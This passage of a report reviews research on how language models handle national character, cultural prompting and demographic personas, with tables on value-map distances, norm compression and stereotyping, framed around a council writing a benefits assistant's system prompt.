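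If the assistant instead assumed that everybody speaks plainly, it would be wrong about 700 residents, 655 from the majority and 45 from the minority. Adding the line would cut total errors by more than half but more than double the errors about the minority.

The council could find out fairly cheaply whether a minority differs in this way. With only 50 respondents from the minority, an estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 77%. But a national survey might include only a handful of people from a small community, and a published national average would not show their answers separately.

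### Whether common beliefs about national character are accurate

Officials who write a trait list may rely on what people in the country commonly believe about themselves instead of consulting a survey. Terracciano and colleagues (2005), in *National character does not reflect mean personality trait level in 49 cultures*, collected such beliefs from 3,989 people and compared them with each culture's average personality scores, which came from self-descriptions and observer ratings. The beliefs were measured reliably but did not match the scores. The researchers called them unfounded stereotypes that may help maintain a national identity.

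Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, argued that the personality scores could be misleading because people judge themselves against those around them. Someone who is often five minutes late may feel unpunctual in a very punctual country and normal elsewhere, so two countries' averages can come out alike even though behaviour differs. Heine and colleagues tested this for conscientiousness, the trait that covers diligence and care. Behavioural and demographic indicators that should go with conscientiousness correlated strongly with beliefs about national character, but not with people's ratings of themselves or their peers.

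The Psychologist points out that conscientious people within a country tend to earn more and live longer, yet average self-rated conscientiousness tends to be lower in richer countries with longer life expectancy. One possible reason is that people in some countries choose more extreme answers. Researchers can look for this habit by having people in each country rate the same fictional characters.

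The agreement Heine and colleagues found may have another explanation. People may see that a country is rich and well organised and conclude that its inhabitants are diligent. Wealth would then correlate with the stereotype whether or not the stereotype was true. Their test also covered only one trait. Fischer and Schwartz say they ruled out comparison with one's own group as an explanation for their results on values, but the 2% share for personality could well be too low.

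The psychologist Lee Jussim and others argue that many stereotypes correspond quite well to measured group averages, and that researchers should test a belief about a group before calling it false. The review *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* supports them on gender stereotypes, which match assessed differences in personality, but finds national and regional stereotypes much less accurate. Northern and southern Italians both believe that southerners are warm and easy-going and northerners cold and organised, but ratings of actual people show no difference between the two groups' personality profiles. Canadians describe themselves as almost the opposite of Americans, yet the average profiles were the same when people in each country rated a compatriot they knew well. Those raters may also have been comparing their acquaintances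 with other people nearby, so the objection about reference groups applies here too.

The belief about Canadians may come from how they write. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* had people judge the personality of an imaginary speaker who used the words most typical of Canadian or of American tweets. Across 30 personality scales, the differences between the two speakers correlated at 0.85 with the differences between the two national stereotypes. But the study chose those words because they distinguish the two countries, and Canadians and Americans share most of their vocabulary. The council's line also concerns speech, so officials could be right about how residents phrase a refusal but wrong to conclude that residents are timid or evasive.

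## Experiments in which the prompt names a country

Officials who distrust their own beliefs about national character could simply name the country in the prompt and let the model fill in the rest from its training. Researchers call this cultural prompting, and TAIDE's sentence about a Taiwanese standpoint works in much the same way. To test it, researchers ask a model survey questions with and without a named country, then compare both sets of answers with those of real respondents.

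### Distance on a map of values

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested 107 countries and territories, while an earlier study had covered five. It used ten questions from two long-running international surveys. The questions cover subjects including happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, the importance of God, abortion and national pride (*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, 2026).

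The answers place each country on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which has two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, equality and participation. A model's answers give a point on the same map, and its error is the straight-line distance to the country's point:

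distance = √((model's *x* − country's *x*)² + (model's *y* − country's *y*)²)

The researchers first told five OpenAI models to answer as an average human being, then as an average human being born and living in a named country. They averaged the results over ten wordings for all but the oldest model. The study first appeared in 2023, and its later version includes GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024.

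When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's (a distance of 0.20) and furthest from Jordan's (4.10). Naming the country cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and Jordan's to 0.36. It brought the answers closer for 71% of countries and territories with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4 Turbo.

For the remaining countries, naming the country made no difference or increased the distance. Finland's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Almost any change would have increased such a small distance, but naming Finland must have moved GPT-4o's answers by at least 2.2 units, nearly as much as the model's average distance from all the countries when the prompt named none. The increases for Luxembourg and Andorra were about as large. Switzerland (0.45 to 2.48) and Taiwan (2.40 to 3.94) completed the five largest increases, and they are the two places whose developers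 published prompts with national values or a national standpoint. Those developers built different models and trained them on local material, so the result may not apply to them, but it is a reason to test such wording before recommending it.

### The same prompt in different models

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, named the country in the system prompt, where a public body would put it. One prompt read "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question." The survey was Hofstede's Values Survey Module 2013, whose 24 questions produce scores on six dimensions. Each of eight models answered it 50 times for each of six countries and 50 times with no country named. Luther and Brown then added up the differences between each model's six scores and the country's.

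The Japanese prompt cut the total difference for DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, from about 252 to 98. The total for OpenAI's GPT-5 fell only from 255 to 253, although its answers changed drastically. Its individualism score fell from 78 to −4, on a scale centred on 50. Its masculinity score fell from 68 to 22, further from Japan's very high score. Improvements on other dimensions must have offset errors like this one. Luther and Brown suggest that GPT-5 moved too far, which would make its portrayal of Japan a caricature.

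Across the six countries combined, the prompts moved seven of the eight models closer to the survey scores and Llama 3.1 further away. But when prompted for France, every model gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones. An official who tested only one model on one country could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about cultural prompting in general.

Better wording helps in some models. Eren, Michalak and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory repeated the map test with five models that anyone can download (*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, 2026). They compared a handwritten prompt ("You are a citizen of X") with instructions from an optimiser, a program that tries many wordings and keeps those that reduce the distance. The table shows the average distances, with the best-performing optimiser in the last column.

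| Model | No country | Handwritten prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimiser did better in four of the five models. The researchers ran it on 80% of the countries at a time and measured the distances for the other 20%. The optimiser had no survey results for the test countries, so the gains probably came from better use of what a model had already learned. But it was minimising the same distance that the researchers used as the score, and that distance still increased for some countries. Eren and colleagues warn that a short distance on the map doesn't guarantee that a model will behave appropriately in a conversation or when analysing a document.

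*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 40 countries that the World Values Survey had covered at least three times since about 1999. The models generally placed a country on this map close to its latest surveyed position, though the positions they gave tended to be several years out of date. They were worse at tracking change, capturing only part of the movement in countries that had moved, adding movement where there had been little, and rarely reproducing a reversal.

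This matters for trait lists because, as Daryani and colleagues point out, portraying a society as unchanging can encourage essentialism. A written list has the same weakness unless somebody updates it, but its author can at least date it, whereas a model's picture of a country has no date.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

A benefits assistant needs to interpret particular things that people say and do, so broad values are of limited use to it. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) is more relevant because it covers specific behaviours. It uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, which combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, laughing, flirting and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations. The scale ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely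 appropriate).

The researchers named a society and asked each of four models to estimate the average rating that respondents there would give a scenario. They repeated every request five times. They explored the results for GPT-5 first, then registered their main predictions before testing them on the other three models.

The table gives the two most important measures, compression and correlation, averaged over the 150 scenarios. Compression is the spread of a model's estimates across societies divided by the spread of the surveyed averages, so a value of 1 means that the estimates vary as much as the surveyed averages do. The correlation shows whether the model identifies which societies are more accepting of a behaviour. A model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

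| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 |

If two societies were one point apart in the survey, a model with a compression of 0.47 would typically place them about half a point apart, and quite possibly in the wrong order. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised compression only slightly, to 0.47–0.54, and the correlation to 0.26–0.40. Compression also persisted when the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was, or used a scale from 0 to 100.

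The models' estimates did reflect general norms. Within a single society, their estimates for the different scenarios correlated with the survey at .83 to .87. A model can correctly estimate that laughing suits a party better than a funeral without knowing anything about the particular society, because this is true almost everywhere.

The models distinguished societies best on kissing and flirting. GPT-5's correlations were .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, against .16 for arguing, .12 for bargaining and .07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar. The 15 behaviours did not include turning down an offer, but the council's line about saying no concerns ordinary talk, where the models were least accurate about national differences.

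Compression is not necessarily a mistake, because somebody who knows little about a society does well to guess near the world average. If guesses correlate with the truth at *r*, the average squared error is smallest when their spread is *r* times the true spread. The models' correlations were .23 to .33, so the best ratio of guessed to true spread would be roughly 0.23 to 0.33. Their actual ratios were 0.43 to 0.49, which means that their differences between societies were smaller than the real ones but still larger than their accuracy justified. A prompt that only told these models to emphasize national differences would probably increase their errors, because they lack information about which society differs, on what, and by how much.

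A weakness of the survey is that on average 70% of each society's respondents were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. In 54 societies with enough students, the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full sample (a correlation of .98). Asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general raised its correlation with the students' answers only from .28 to .30. On three values that representative surveys had also measured, such as belief in God, the two sets of national averages correlated at .73 to .85. The reliance on students is therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' errors, though none of these checks measures what older residents without a degree think about everyday manners.

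### What a model assumes when nobody names a country

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the four models to rate the scenarios with no society named. For three models, the resulting profile was closest to the one the same model gave for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was closest and the United States second. These default profiles matched the survey responses of actual Americans less well, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th of 90 societies.

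The answers models give when no country is named also match the views of some people within a country better than others. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models without naming a country, and compared the replies with those of 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated or from more western parts of Europe. Agreement also varied with occupation and religion. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement as the other 15 characteristics together, and combining country with those characteristics explained considerably more than either did alone.

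Naming the country would therefore address only part of the mismatch between a model's default values and its users' values. People who apply for benefits tend to have low incomes, so a benefits assistant's defaults are probably closer to the values of the officials who test it than to those of its users. A line in the prompt about what "residents" value does not correct for this difference.

### Asking in the local language

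Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in local languages, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The prompts still named the society, so the results don't show whether a deployer could get local knowledge just from residents writing in their own language. Correlations rose by .04 to .12. The shortfall in variation shrank by 22% to 69%, depending on the model, but every model still made the societies too similar. Some of the extra variation was also inaccurate. When the researchers asked about four countries in each of those countries' languages, the added differences matched the survey better in two models but not in the other two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the surveyed differences between them in English or in Arabic.

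Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, looked at factual questions on local subjects and found more reason for optimism. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages, with culture-specific questions mostly taken from regional tests and general questions that require no local knowledge. Each set appeared both in English and in the local language. Since models usually understand English better, a poor score in Nepali might reflect poor Nepali instead of missing knowledge of Nepal. The researchers therefore subtracted one language gap from the other:

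knowledge gap = (local − English ability on local questions) − (local − English ability on general questions)

In 98% of the combinations of model and language, the local language compared better with English on local questions than on general ones. For Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest resources, models scored on average 1.22 points of estimated ability lower than in English on general questions but only 0.27 lower on local ones, a difference of 0.95. A Nepali office would still get more correct answers from the average model in English. Models answered local questions better in Chinese and French than in English.

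So the models have some local knowledge that is hard to retrieve in English. It is less clear whether this also holds for everyday norms, because Zhang and colleagues tested questions with correct answers that can be looked up. A model may retrieve a rule of inheritance law more easily in Greek without getting better at interpreting a hesitant reply.

The choice of language can also change advice. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated a friend's depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the information in English rather than Chinese. Naming a culture also had an effect, but it depended on the model. A bilingual resident might get different advice from a health service depending on which language they wrote in, even if the system prompt listed no cultural traits.

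### Stories from a named country

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) tested both short answers and longer texts. In their opening example, GPT-4o was asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it gave the locally correct answer, "green".

The short-answer questions were in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, and each offered one American and one local option. A typical question was which of two names the user was more likely to have. Adding "I live in Turkey" or the equivalent substantially raised the share of local answers. In Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, the share rose from 56% to 91% for Turkey and from 62% to 88% for Bangladesh.

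The researchers also tried a weaker hint, putting a single local word before the question, such as a dish, a city or a currency, and this closed most of the gap. A benefits assistant whose prompt names the municipality and its offices may already have enough context about where its users live, without any statement about what they are like.

The longer texts showed a drawback. The researchers gave the models 24 writing tasks, including a recipe for a local dish, a story about a boy and his kite, and an explanation of photosynthesis, and collected 30 versions of each. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the versions were, where a score of 1 means identical. The figures below are averages over all the languages.

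| Model | Similarity without the country | Similarity with the country |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

Every model's texts became slightly more alike when the prompt named a country, though for GPT-4o the increase was about the size of the statistical uncertainty. Part of the increase may be harmless, because recipes from one country should be more alike than recipes from anywhere. The measure can't distinguish this expected similarity from increased use of clichés, and the study had no collection of stories by real Turks or Bangladeshis to show how varied the texts should have been.

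The researchers had GPT-4o compare pairs of texts and pick the more stereotypical one. It picked texts whose prompts named a country far more often. But a story with no local content can hardly be stereotypical of Turkey, and GPT-4o may mistake any local detail for a cliché. GPT-4o also rated the texts from prompts that named a country as more faithful to the culture in all five languages. On this evidence, naming the country made the texts both more local and more clichéd. Veselovsky and colleagues say that people from the cultures concerned should repeat the evaluation.

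They also tried to get the local content without the label, by changing the model's internal activity. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers that it updates layer by layer. The researchers recorded these numbers for prompts with and without a line such as "I live in Turkey", and calculated the average difference:

*v* = average with the country − average without the country

They then removed the country from the prompt and steered the model instead, adding a multiple of *v* to the numbers at one layer while it wrote. In Gemma 2 9B, the average similarity of the texts over the five languages was 0.331 with no country, 0.372 with the country named and 0.338 with steering, so steering preserved nearly all of the variety. GPT-4o judged the steered texts less stereotypical than those with a named country in every language but French, and more faithful to the culture in every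 language but Turkish.

Steering also localised answers less than naming the country did. On the question about names, 61% of answers were local with neither, 72–75% with steering and 91% with the country named. Some of the variety that steering preserved may come from texts it barely changed. Steering also sometimes produced answers from the wrong country. Asked to describe a traditional dance, the model steered towards Turkey chose the dabke, which it attributed to Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine, and the one steered towards Bangladesh chose a dance from southern India. A council that can use a model only through a company's interface can't steer it this way, though one that runs an open model such as Apertus could. Researchers have since developed other steering methods.

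### Too similar between countries and within them

Models seem to need more emphasis on national differences when they make societies too similar, and less when their stories turn into national clichés. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Eriksson and colleagues tested only *m*, the average for each society, and not how much its members disagree. The texts that Veselovsky and colleagues collected are evidence about *e*, the variety around that average.

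A model can understate both the variance between countries and the variance within them, yet overstate the share of the total that country accounts for. Suppose that directness is scored from 0 to 10, that two equally large countries average 4 and 6, and that individuals within each have a standard deviation of 2. The variance between the countries is then 1 and the variance within them is 4, so country accounts for 20% of the total. If a model puts the averages at 4.5 and 5.5 and the standard deviation within each country at 0.5, both variances are 0.25 and country accounts for 50%.

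This model halves the difference between the two countries but greatly overstates how well nationality predicts the way a person speaks. Correcting only the averages would make this worse. With the true averages of 4 and 6 and the same narrow spread, the share of the model's variation explained by country would rise to 80%.

These experiments leave it uncertain how narrow the range of the real models' answers is. In Wightman and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times to 77% of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 did so for 15%. But repeated answers from one model are not a sample of residents, which is why Daryani and colleagues avoided the method. Experiments with personas defined by ethnicity, gender or age measure variety within groups more directly.

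Compression and the weak correlations are reasons to give models local information. If a model can't tell which societies accept bargaining in a given situation, adding the country's name won't help, but the model could use a survey result included in the prompt. The rise in similarity and stereotyping is a reason not to substitute the name for that information, because the name leads the model to use whatever its training data associate with the country, even when it is writing a story about a kite.

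The council's line about refusals gives more information than a label but less than a measurement, since it gives the direction in which the town differs but not how many residents hedge. A line stating that about 70% of residents soften a refusal and 30% say no plainly would at least give the model a reason to ask what a resident means by "Tuesday could be difficult".

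## Experiments with personas: caricature and flattening of groups

A line that gives both figures helps only if the model's replies allow for both kinds of resident. The closest tests of this are experiments with personas, in which researchers tell a model to answer as a woman, a conservative or a person with impaired vision, and compare its answers with those of real members of the group or with its answers when the prompt names no group. Most of the groups in these experiments are American.

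### Measuring stereotypes and caricature

Early measures counted words. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They looked for words significantly more common in one group's descriptions than in those of White people and of men, the groups that English texts usually leave unlabelled. In the GPT-4 examples, an Asian woman has almond-shaped eyes and a petite frame. Much of this vocabulary is flattering, so a search for insults would miss it.

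An earlier study had given the same prompts to Black and White Americans and collected their self-descriptions. The models' texts contained a larger share of words from an existing list of racial stereotypes than these self-descriptions did. But the list is a crude measure, since it includes "tall" and "athletic" as stereotypes of Black people, and GPT-3.5's White personas used more of the words on that list than its Black personas did.

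Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, measured caricature in two steps, using three sets of 100 texts. For a nonbinary persona and the topic of computers, GPT-4 wrote comments on computers as a nonbinary person (the test texts), comments on computers as "a person" (the topic texts), and comments as a nonbinary person with no topic (the persona texts). If a program can't tell the test texts from the topic texts, there is no caricature. If it can, the researchers find the words that separate the persona texts from the topic texts, draw an axis between the two sets of words, and calculate how closely each set of texts lines up with it:

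exaggeration = (test − topic) ÷ (persona − topic)

A score of 0 means the comment reads like one anyone might make about computers, and a score of 1 means it reads like a text about being nonbinary rather than about computers.

In simulated forum posts, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest for caricature. General subjects such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. This is mildly reassuring for a benefits assistant, since residents mostly ask about particular claims. The calculation includes no texts by real people, so it can't show how often nonbinary people mention their identity when discussing computers. It also misses some stereotypes. The woman persona had one of the lower scores, even though GPT-4, given no topic, wrote a post as a woman praising her new vacuum cleaner.

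### Answers from outside the group

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. This made it possible to test whether a model's answer was closer to what members of a group write or to what outsiders imagine they would write.

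For each model answer, the researchers found the group member's answer and the imitator's answer closest to it in meaning, and compared the two distances. They used five other measures as checks, for a total of 24 comparisons per identity across the four models. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitators' answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the imbalance persisted for non-binary people (32 of 48) but not for White people (15 of 48). It did not appear when the task was to label a message as toxic or to reword a text positively.

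Wang and colleagues' explanation is that people seldom state their identity when they write online, so a text that names a group may well come from an outsider. This probably applies less to nationality, because writing in Traditional Chinese is some evidence of where the author lives.

To measure flattening, the researchers collected 100 answers per identity from each model. Their measures included the average difference between answers and how many points of a five-point scale the answers covered. The models' answers varied less than people's on almost every measure. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points. When the question was about life as a non-binary person, the models' answers repeatedly mentioned others ignoring the person's pronouns, while one human participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they".

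The remedies helped only partly:

- Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants. Names made less difference for White men and women.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, increased variety. But GPT-4 was writing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's in meaning.
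- Where the aim was only to collect a wide range of ideas, personas without demographic labels worked at least as well. One of these had a cat named George.

### How much a group label explains

Flattening and caricature both affect how well a group label predicts an answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured this with the share of variation that researchers also use to compare countries:

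stereotyping index = share explained by group in the model's answers − share explained by group in people's answers

One study gave demographic profiles to two Claude and two Llama models and compared their answers with the US General Social Survey and with the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% in the models' answers. This is an extreme case. The median index was between 3 and 14 percentage points, excluding one combination of model and prompt that mostly produced unusable answers. The more capable models did no better than the smallest.

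Chen and colleagues use "flattening" to mean blurring the differences between groups, and they call this result the opposite. But as with countries, the share also rises when there is less variety within groups, so the result is compatible with the flattening Wang and colleagues found.

A high index can also come from sensible guessing. In the town where 77% of the majority and 30% of the minority hedge their refusals, group membership explains about 13% of the variation in how people refuse. A model that must give one answer per resident will be correct most often if it answers "hedges" for everyone in the majority and "says no" for everyone in the minority. Those answers would be correct for about 760 of 1,000 residents, compared with 700 if it answered "hedges" for everybody. Yet group membership would explain 100% of the variation in the model's answers.

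This seems to explain only part of Chen and colleagues' results. The exaggeration also appeared when the models gave a probability for every option, which allowed them to represent disagreement within a group. The models also predicted answers poorly. A table of the most common answer for each demographic group matched or beat every model on the American survey. On the World Values Survey, the table was 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the models' single answers.

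In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a setup that more closely resembled an assistant that knows something about its user. They gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 survey respondents, including age, education and occupation, and had them answer 55 questions about values for each respondent. In another condition, they replaced the profile with a simulated conversation with the respondent about careers or investments.

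"Fit" in the table is the average correlation between the model's answers and the respondent's own. "Pull" is the percentage of respondents for whom the model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the respondent's own answers were. A randomly chosen member of the group would be closer about 50% of the time. The conversation columns average the two subjects.

| Model | Fit, no information | Fit, profile | Fit, conversation | Pull, profile | Pull, conversation |
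|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |

Profiles improved the fit in five models, all of which had a pull above 50%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gained accuracy by stereotyping. But a high pull alone does not prove error, because a statistician who knew only a respondent's group and answered with its typical values would have a pull of 100%. Qwen2.5-7B's result is more worrying, because the profile drew its answers towards the group and made them less accurate.

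Conversation reduced the pull in every model, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the evidence it contains about the individual. But for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the fit was also worse than with no information, so their answers may have become noisier rather than more individual. Eighty real conversations had a similar effect on three of four models, but that test measured only distance from the group. These results leave uncertain how readily an assistant would set aside a belief about residents after a few messages from one of them.

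### When personas help, and whom

Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) found clearer benefits in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*. They used six open models and four surveys from the United States and Germany, and built personas from five attributes chosen separately for each question. These could include attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. Personas brought the predicted distribution of answers closer to the real one than a prompt without a persona did, whatever method the researchers used to choose the attributes.

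The match was best on the questions that divided people most. Without personas, models did better on questions where most people agreed, presumably because a model's default is close to a single majority answer. Attributes chosen from correlations in survey data also worked better than those the models selected, which is a reason for a council to consult data before deciding what to tell an assistant. But Fröhling and colleagues compared only totals, so a model could correctly predict that 70% of residents hedge and still be wrong about which ones.

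Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same while errors shift between groups. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models personas built from up to eight demographic attributes of American respondents. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 37.0% to 36.6% in Llama-2-13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% in Qwen3-4B, while random guessing would score 27.3%. In the Llama model, personas raised accuracy for low-income respondents from 34.7% to 36.6% but lowered it for middle-income respondents from 37.9% to 36.7%. Accuracy for low-income respondents also rose in the Qwen model, so personas might slightly help the people who use a benefits office.

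The largest shifts tended to occur in the smallest groups. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose by 4.3 points for 15 Orthodox Christians and fell by 2.6 points for 27 Buddhists. With so few people and one answer per question, these changes could easily be due to chance. A council would have the same difficulty telling whether a prompt helps or harms its smallest communities.

Some personas make very little difference. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026), three models labelled social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal while playing 21 personas. Agreement between the labels from GPT-OSS-120B's personas was 0.81 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most personas made Mistral Medium more accurate than it was without one, while all of them made Qwen3-32B less accurate. Two other tasks included labels from real demographic groups.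 Matching the persona to a group had little effect on how well the model's labels matched that group's, and it worsened the match with older African Americans in particular.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) also reports that models often portrayed demographic groups with very different opinions as nearly alike. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), personality descriptions such as "feels confident when leading" left most stereotyped word associations unchanged, largely because the models' associations were already at the maximum.

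Amplification therefore seems to depend on the label and the task. Political labels have the strongest effects in several of these experiments. They produced Chen and colleagues' most extreme figures, and in Mistral Medium, agreement between personas was 0.57 for political labels and at least 0.83 for every other kind. Open questions about identity elicit more caricature than labelling tasks do.

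The starting point of a persona may also matter. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) describes a method that starts with a description of an individual and adapts it to a target group. Human reviewers found possible stereotypes in only 9 of 210 adapted personas. This lends some support to Singapore's decision to build its simulated citizens from focus groups, though the reviewers checked the descriptions and not the output a model produced from them.

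### New questions, new wording, new models

A council might test a prompt on a few dozen questions and then use it for thousands. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how much such a test can be trusted. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as high or low tolerance of risk, and measured how much this shifted a model's preference between two answers.

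The study tested 57 attributes on seven small open models, comparing each model before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Using 181 questions, the researchers estimated how much this training strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect, then used the estimates to predict the effects on 45 new questions. In most models, separate estimates for each attribute and type of task predicted better than a single multiplier for all of them, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two models.

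Patterns from one model barely improved predictions for another. After a change of wording, fresh measurements predicted results better than the old pattern in all six models tested, although changing the examples or the country in the prompt often reduced the old pattern's accuracy less. Officials would be wise to repeat the test when they rewrite a line of the prompt or their supplier replaces the model.

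### What a model adds to three facts

A related problem is that assistants that remember their users may record things nobody told them. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, typically an occupation and a hobby or two. The models then carried out six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's apartment. Another model classified every claim about the user as grounded in the facts, a reasonable one-step inference from them, a stereotype, or an invention.

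over-inference rate = (stereotypes + inventions) ÷ all claims about the user

On a sample of 400 claims, a human agreed with the judging model 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. Over-inference rates ranged from 35% to 49%. Inventions were more common (31% of claims on average) than stereotypes (10.5%). The rate varied widely by task, with 27% for gifts and 59% for apartments, which a model can hardly describe from three facts without inventing something.

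The rate was 44.8% for users who fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and 37.0% for users who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. It was higher for users who fitted a stereotype in all 12 models. But users with no obvious relation to a stereotype had a rate of 43.9%, so fitting one added only about one point. Most of the difference came from users who defied a stereotype, perhaps because an unexpected fact makes the usual conclusions less likely. The rate also counts unsupported claims that happen to be true, so it doesn't measure which group the models were wrong about more often.

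### Speaking as a resident and serving one

A trait list avoids some of the risks of a persona because it describes the people the model is serving and does not instruct the model to speak as one of them. A benefits assistant replies in its own voice, so it has no reason to open with "Hey girl!" the way GPT-4 did when Wang and colleagues had it answer as a Black woman.

Another, possibly greater, risk is that models may exaggerate group differences more when predicting what someone else means than when playing a role. An assistant has to make such predictions to act on an instruction like "people here avoid saying no directly". *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two tasks in GPT-4o mini and a Llama model. When the models gave a persona's own interpretations, a program used to identify the persona's social group did little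 better than chance in most subject areas. When they predicted other people's interpretations, the program was often right more than 90% of the time, far more than for human answers. Neither model is recent, and the task was free association, which differs from interpreting a message about an appointment.

A demographic label can still do harm when it is in the system prompt. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models but leave racial disparities intact*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) used system prompts that told four small models to pretend to be a person of a given age, race and gender, and had them rate their emotions about news headlines. Black personas gave more negative ratings in 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons with White personas. The difference persisted for headlines unrelated to race. No real people rated the headlines, so the experiment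 can't show which ratings were unrealistic, but changing the label was enough to change the models' responses to the same text.

The council's four lines contain no such label, but the possible fifth line, "Newer residents are blunt", would introduce one. The assistant would have to guess who counts as newer from a surname or an unusual phrase, and it might take that person's hesitant "Tuesday could be difficult" as a firm yes.

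## Experiments that put group information or norms in the system prompt

Few researchers have tested prompts that describe the people a model serves, as a trait list does. One team told models who was asking, such as a socialist or a Muslim. Another gave models a list of the health norms that the person asking followed or rejected.

### The same identity in two places

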